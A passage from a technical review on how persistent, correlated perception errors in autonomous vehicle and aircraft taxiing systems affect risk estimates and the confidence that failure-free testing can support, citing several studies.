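Conditions that persist over time also make successive errors correlated, even if no error affects another. Watson and colleagues study a neural network that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimates the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If taxiing is split equally between bright and dark conditions, and errors are independent within each, ten successive errors are about 90 times as likely as they would be if errors occurred independently at the average rate. Watson and colleagues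 avoid this underestimate by modelling each lighting condition separately and bounding the risk for any order of conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead draws the environment from one distribution at each time step. If these draws are independent, the model will produce too few long periods of darkness.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, place an alternating process like that of Esary and colleagues inside a closed loop. A simulated cruise control loses the vehicle ahead and finds it again at fixed rates. With the first pair of rates, it fails to detect that vehicle 11% of the time, and all four controllers tested keep the following distance under control. With the second pair, it fails 43% of the time, and only the controller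 designed around the switching process succeeds. The losses are associated in time because the process satisfies the 1966 theorem. But Yan and colleagues assume the rates instead of measuring them, and the rates do not change with distance, so an error affects the car's motion but not the chance of another error.

### Evidence that perception errors persist

Trackers often assume that a detector's misses are independent from one time step to the next. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example in which a detector misses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and its black surfaces absorb the laser light, and then finds it again. Suppose that the tracker initially assigns a probability of 0.999 to the car's existence and treats each miss as an independent event with probability 0.05. After three misses,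 the probability that the car exists falls to 0.11. If the tracker instead uses a two-state chain with the same average miss rate, which allows for a car that stays undetectable for a while, the probability falls only to 0.875. This change improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tested.

Zhu and Feng measured the effect of ignoring such persistence when simulating traffic lights that set their timing from what passing automated vehicles detect. With perfect detection, drivers waited 58.1 seconds on average. Random misses at realistic rates for each distance raised the average to 63.6 seconds. A model that predicts misses from the positions and sizes of surrounding vehicles raised it to 76.8 seconds, although the average number of detected vehicles was similar. In that model, a truck can hide the same stretch of road for many cycles, and the traffic lights then allow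 too little time for the vehicles behind it. The misses also cluster in space, so persistence may not account for the whole difference.

More recent evidence comes from monitors designed to recognise when a detector has missed something. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) report in *TRIM* that earlier monitors for lidar detectors judged each frame separately. When a monitor also used the preceding frames, its probability of ranking a frame with a miss above a frame without one rose from 0.686 to 0.704. In a related test, a monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones, and Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may be part of the reason. The gain from adding frames was small, and they did not measure how long misses last.

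Errors can last for seconds when software must recognise a situation rather than a single object. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports that roadworks warnings began too early or too late by a mean of 81 frames (2.7 seconds) and a median of 39 frames. A rule that tolerates ten or fifteen wrong frames would not filter out an error that long.

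### What failure-free runs can show

Positive dependence makes the series product conservative for predicting risk, but it also makes the product overstate the evidence from a failure-free test. Such a test is a series system that has worked, which is more likely under association than under independence. If cycles were independent, a module that failed in 0.1% of them would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure. The two-state chain has the same failure rate but a 74% chance of passing. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 29,900 cycles.

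The assessor usually doesn't know how strong the dependence is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat both the failure probability and the probability that one failure follows another as unknown. They expect failures to cluster because inputs can linger in a region that the software handles badly, and because a first failure can corrupt the software's internal state. The assessor states only a few prior beliefs, such as 75% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.00001. They then calculate the lowest confidence, consistent with those beliefs and the test results, that the failure probability is within a required limit.

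In one example, software succeeds on 100,000 runs. An assessor who assumes that the runs are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives positive dependence between runs a prior probability of 0.35%, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. The worst case is software that fails on every run or on none. If there is a 10% chance that it always fails, it has a 90% chance of passing a test of any length.

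More failure-free runs can even reduce the assessor's confidence. As successes accumulate, independent runs with any fixed failure probability above zero become a less likely explanation, while complete dependence explains a million successes as well as ten. Confidence doesn't collapse like this if the software might have no faults at all, but it is still limited. An assessor who starts out 70% sure that there are no faults, and gives positive dependence a 10% prior probability, cannot be guaranteed more than about 87.5% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001.

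A few failures can help the assessor gain confidence, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out complete dependence. If the assessor's initial doubts are weak enough, confidence can then approach certainty, though each failure greatly increases the number of successful runs needed. Doubts about negative dependence have almost no effect on confidence when every run succeeds.

These are worst-case results for an assessor with very limited prior knowledge. A tester who has measured how long failures last can rule out the most extreme forms of dependence. Longer test units also help. Salako and Zhao allow one run to cover a whole sequence of inputs, and they consider independence reasonable when demands are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between demands. A tester could therefore count complete encounters with pedestrians, recorded on different days, instead of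 camera frames. If those encounters are independent, the usual counts of failure-free demands apply, however strongly the cycles within each encounter depend on one another.
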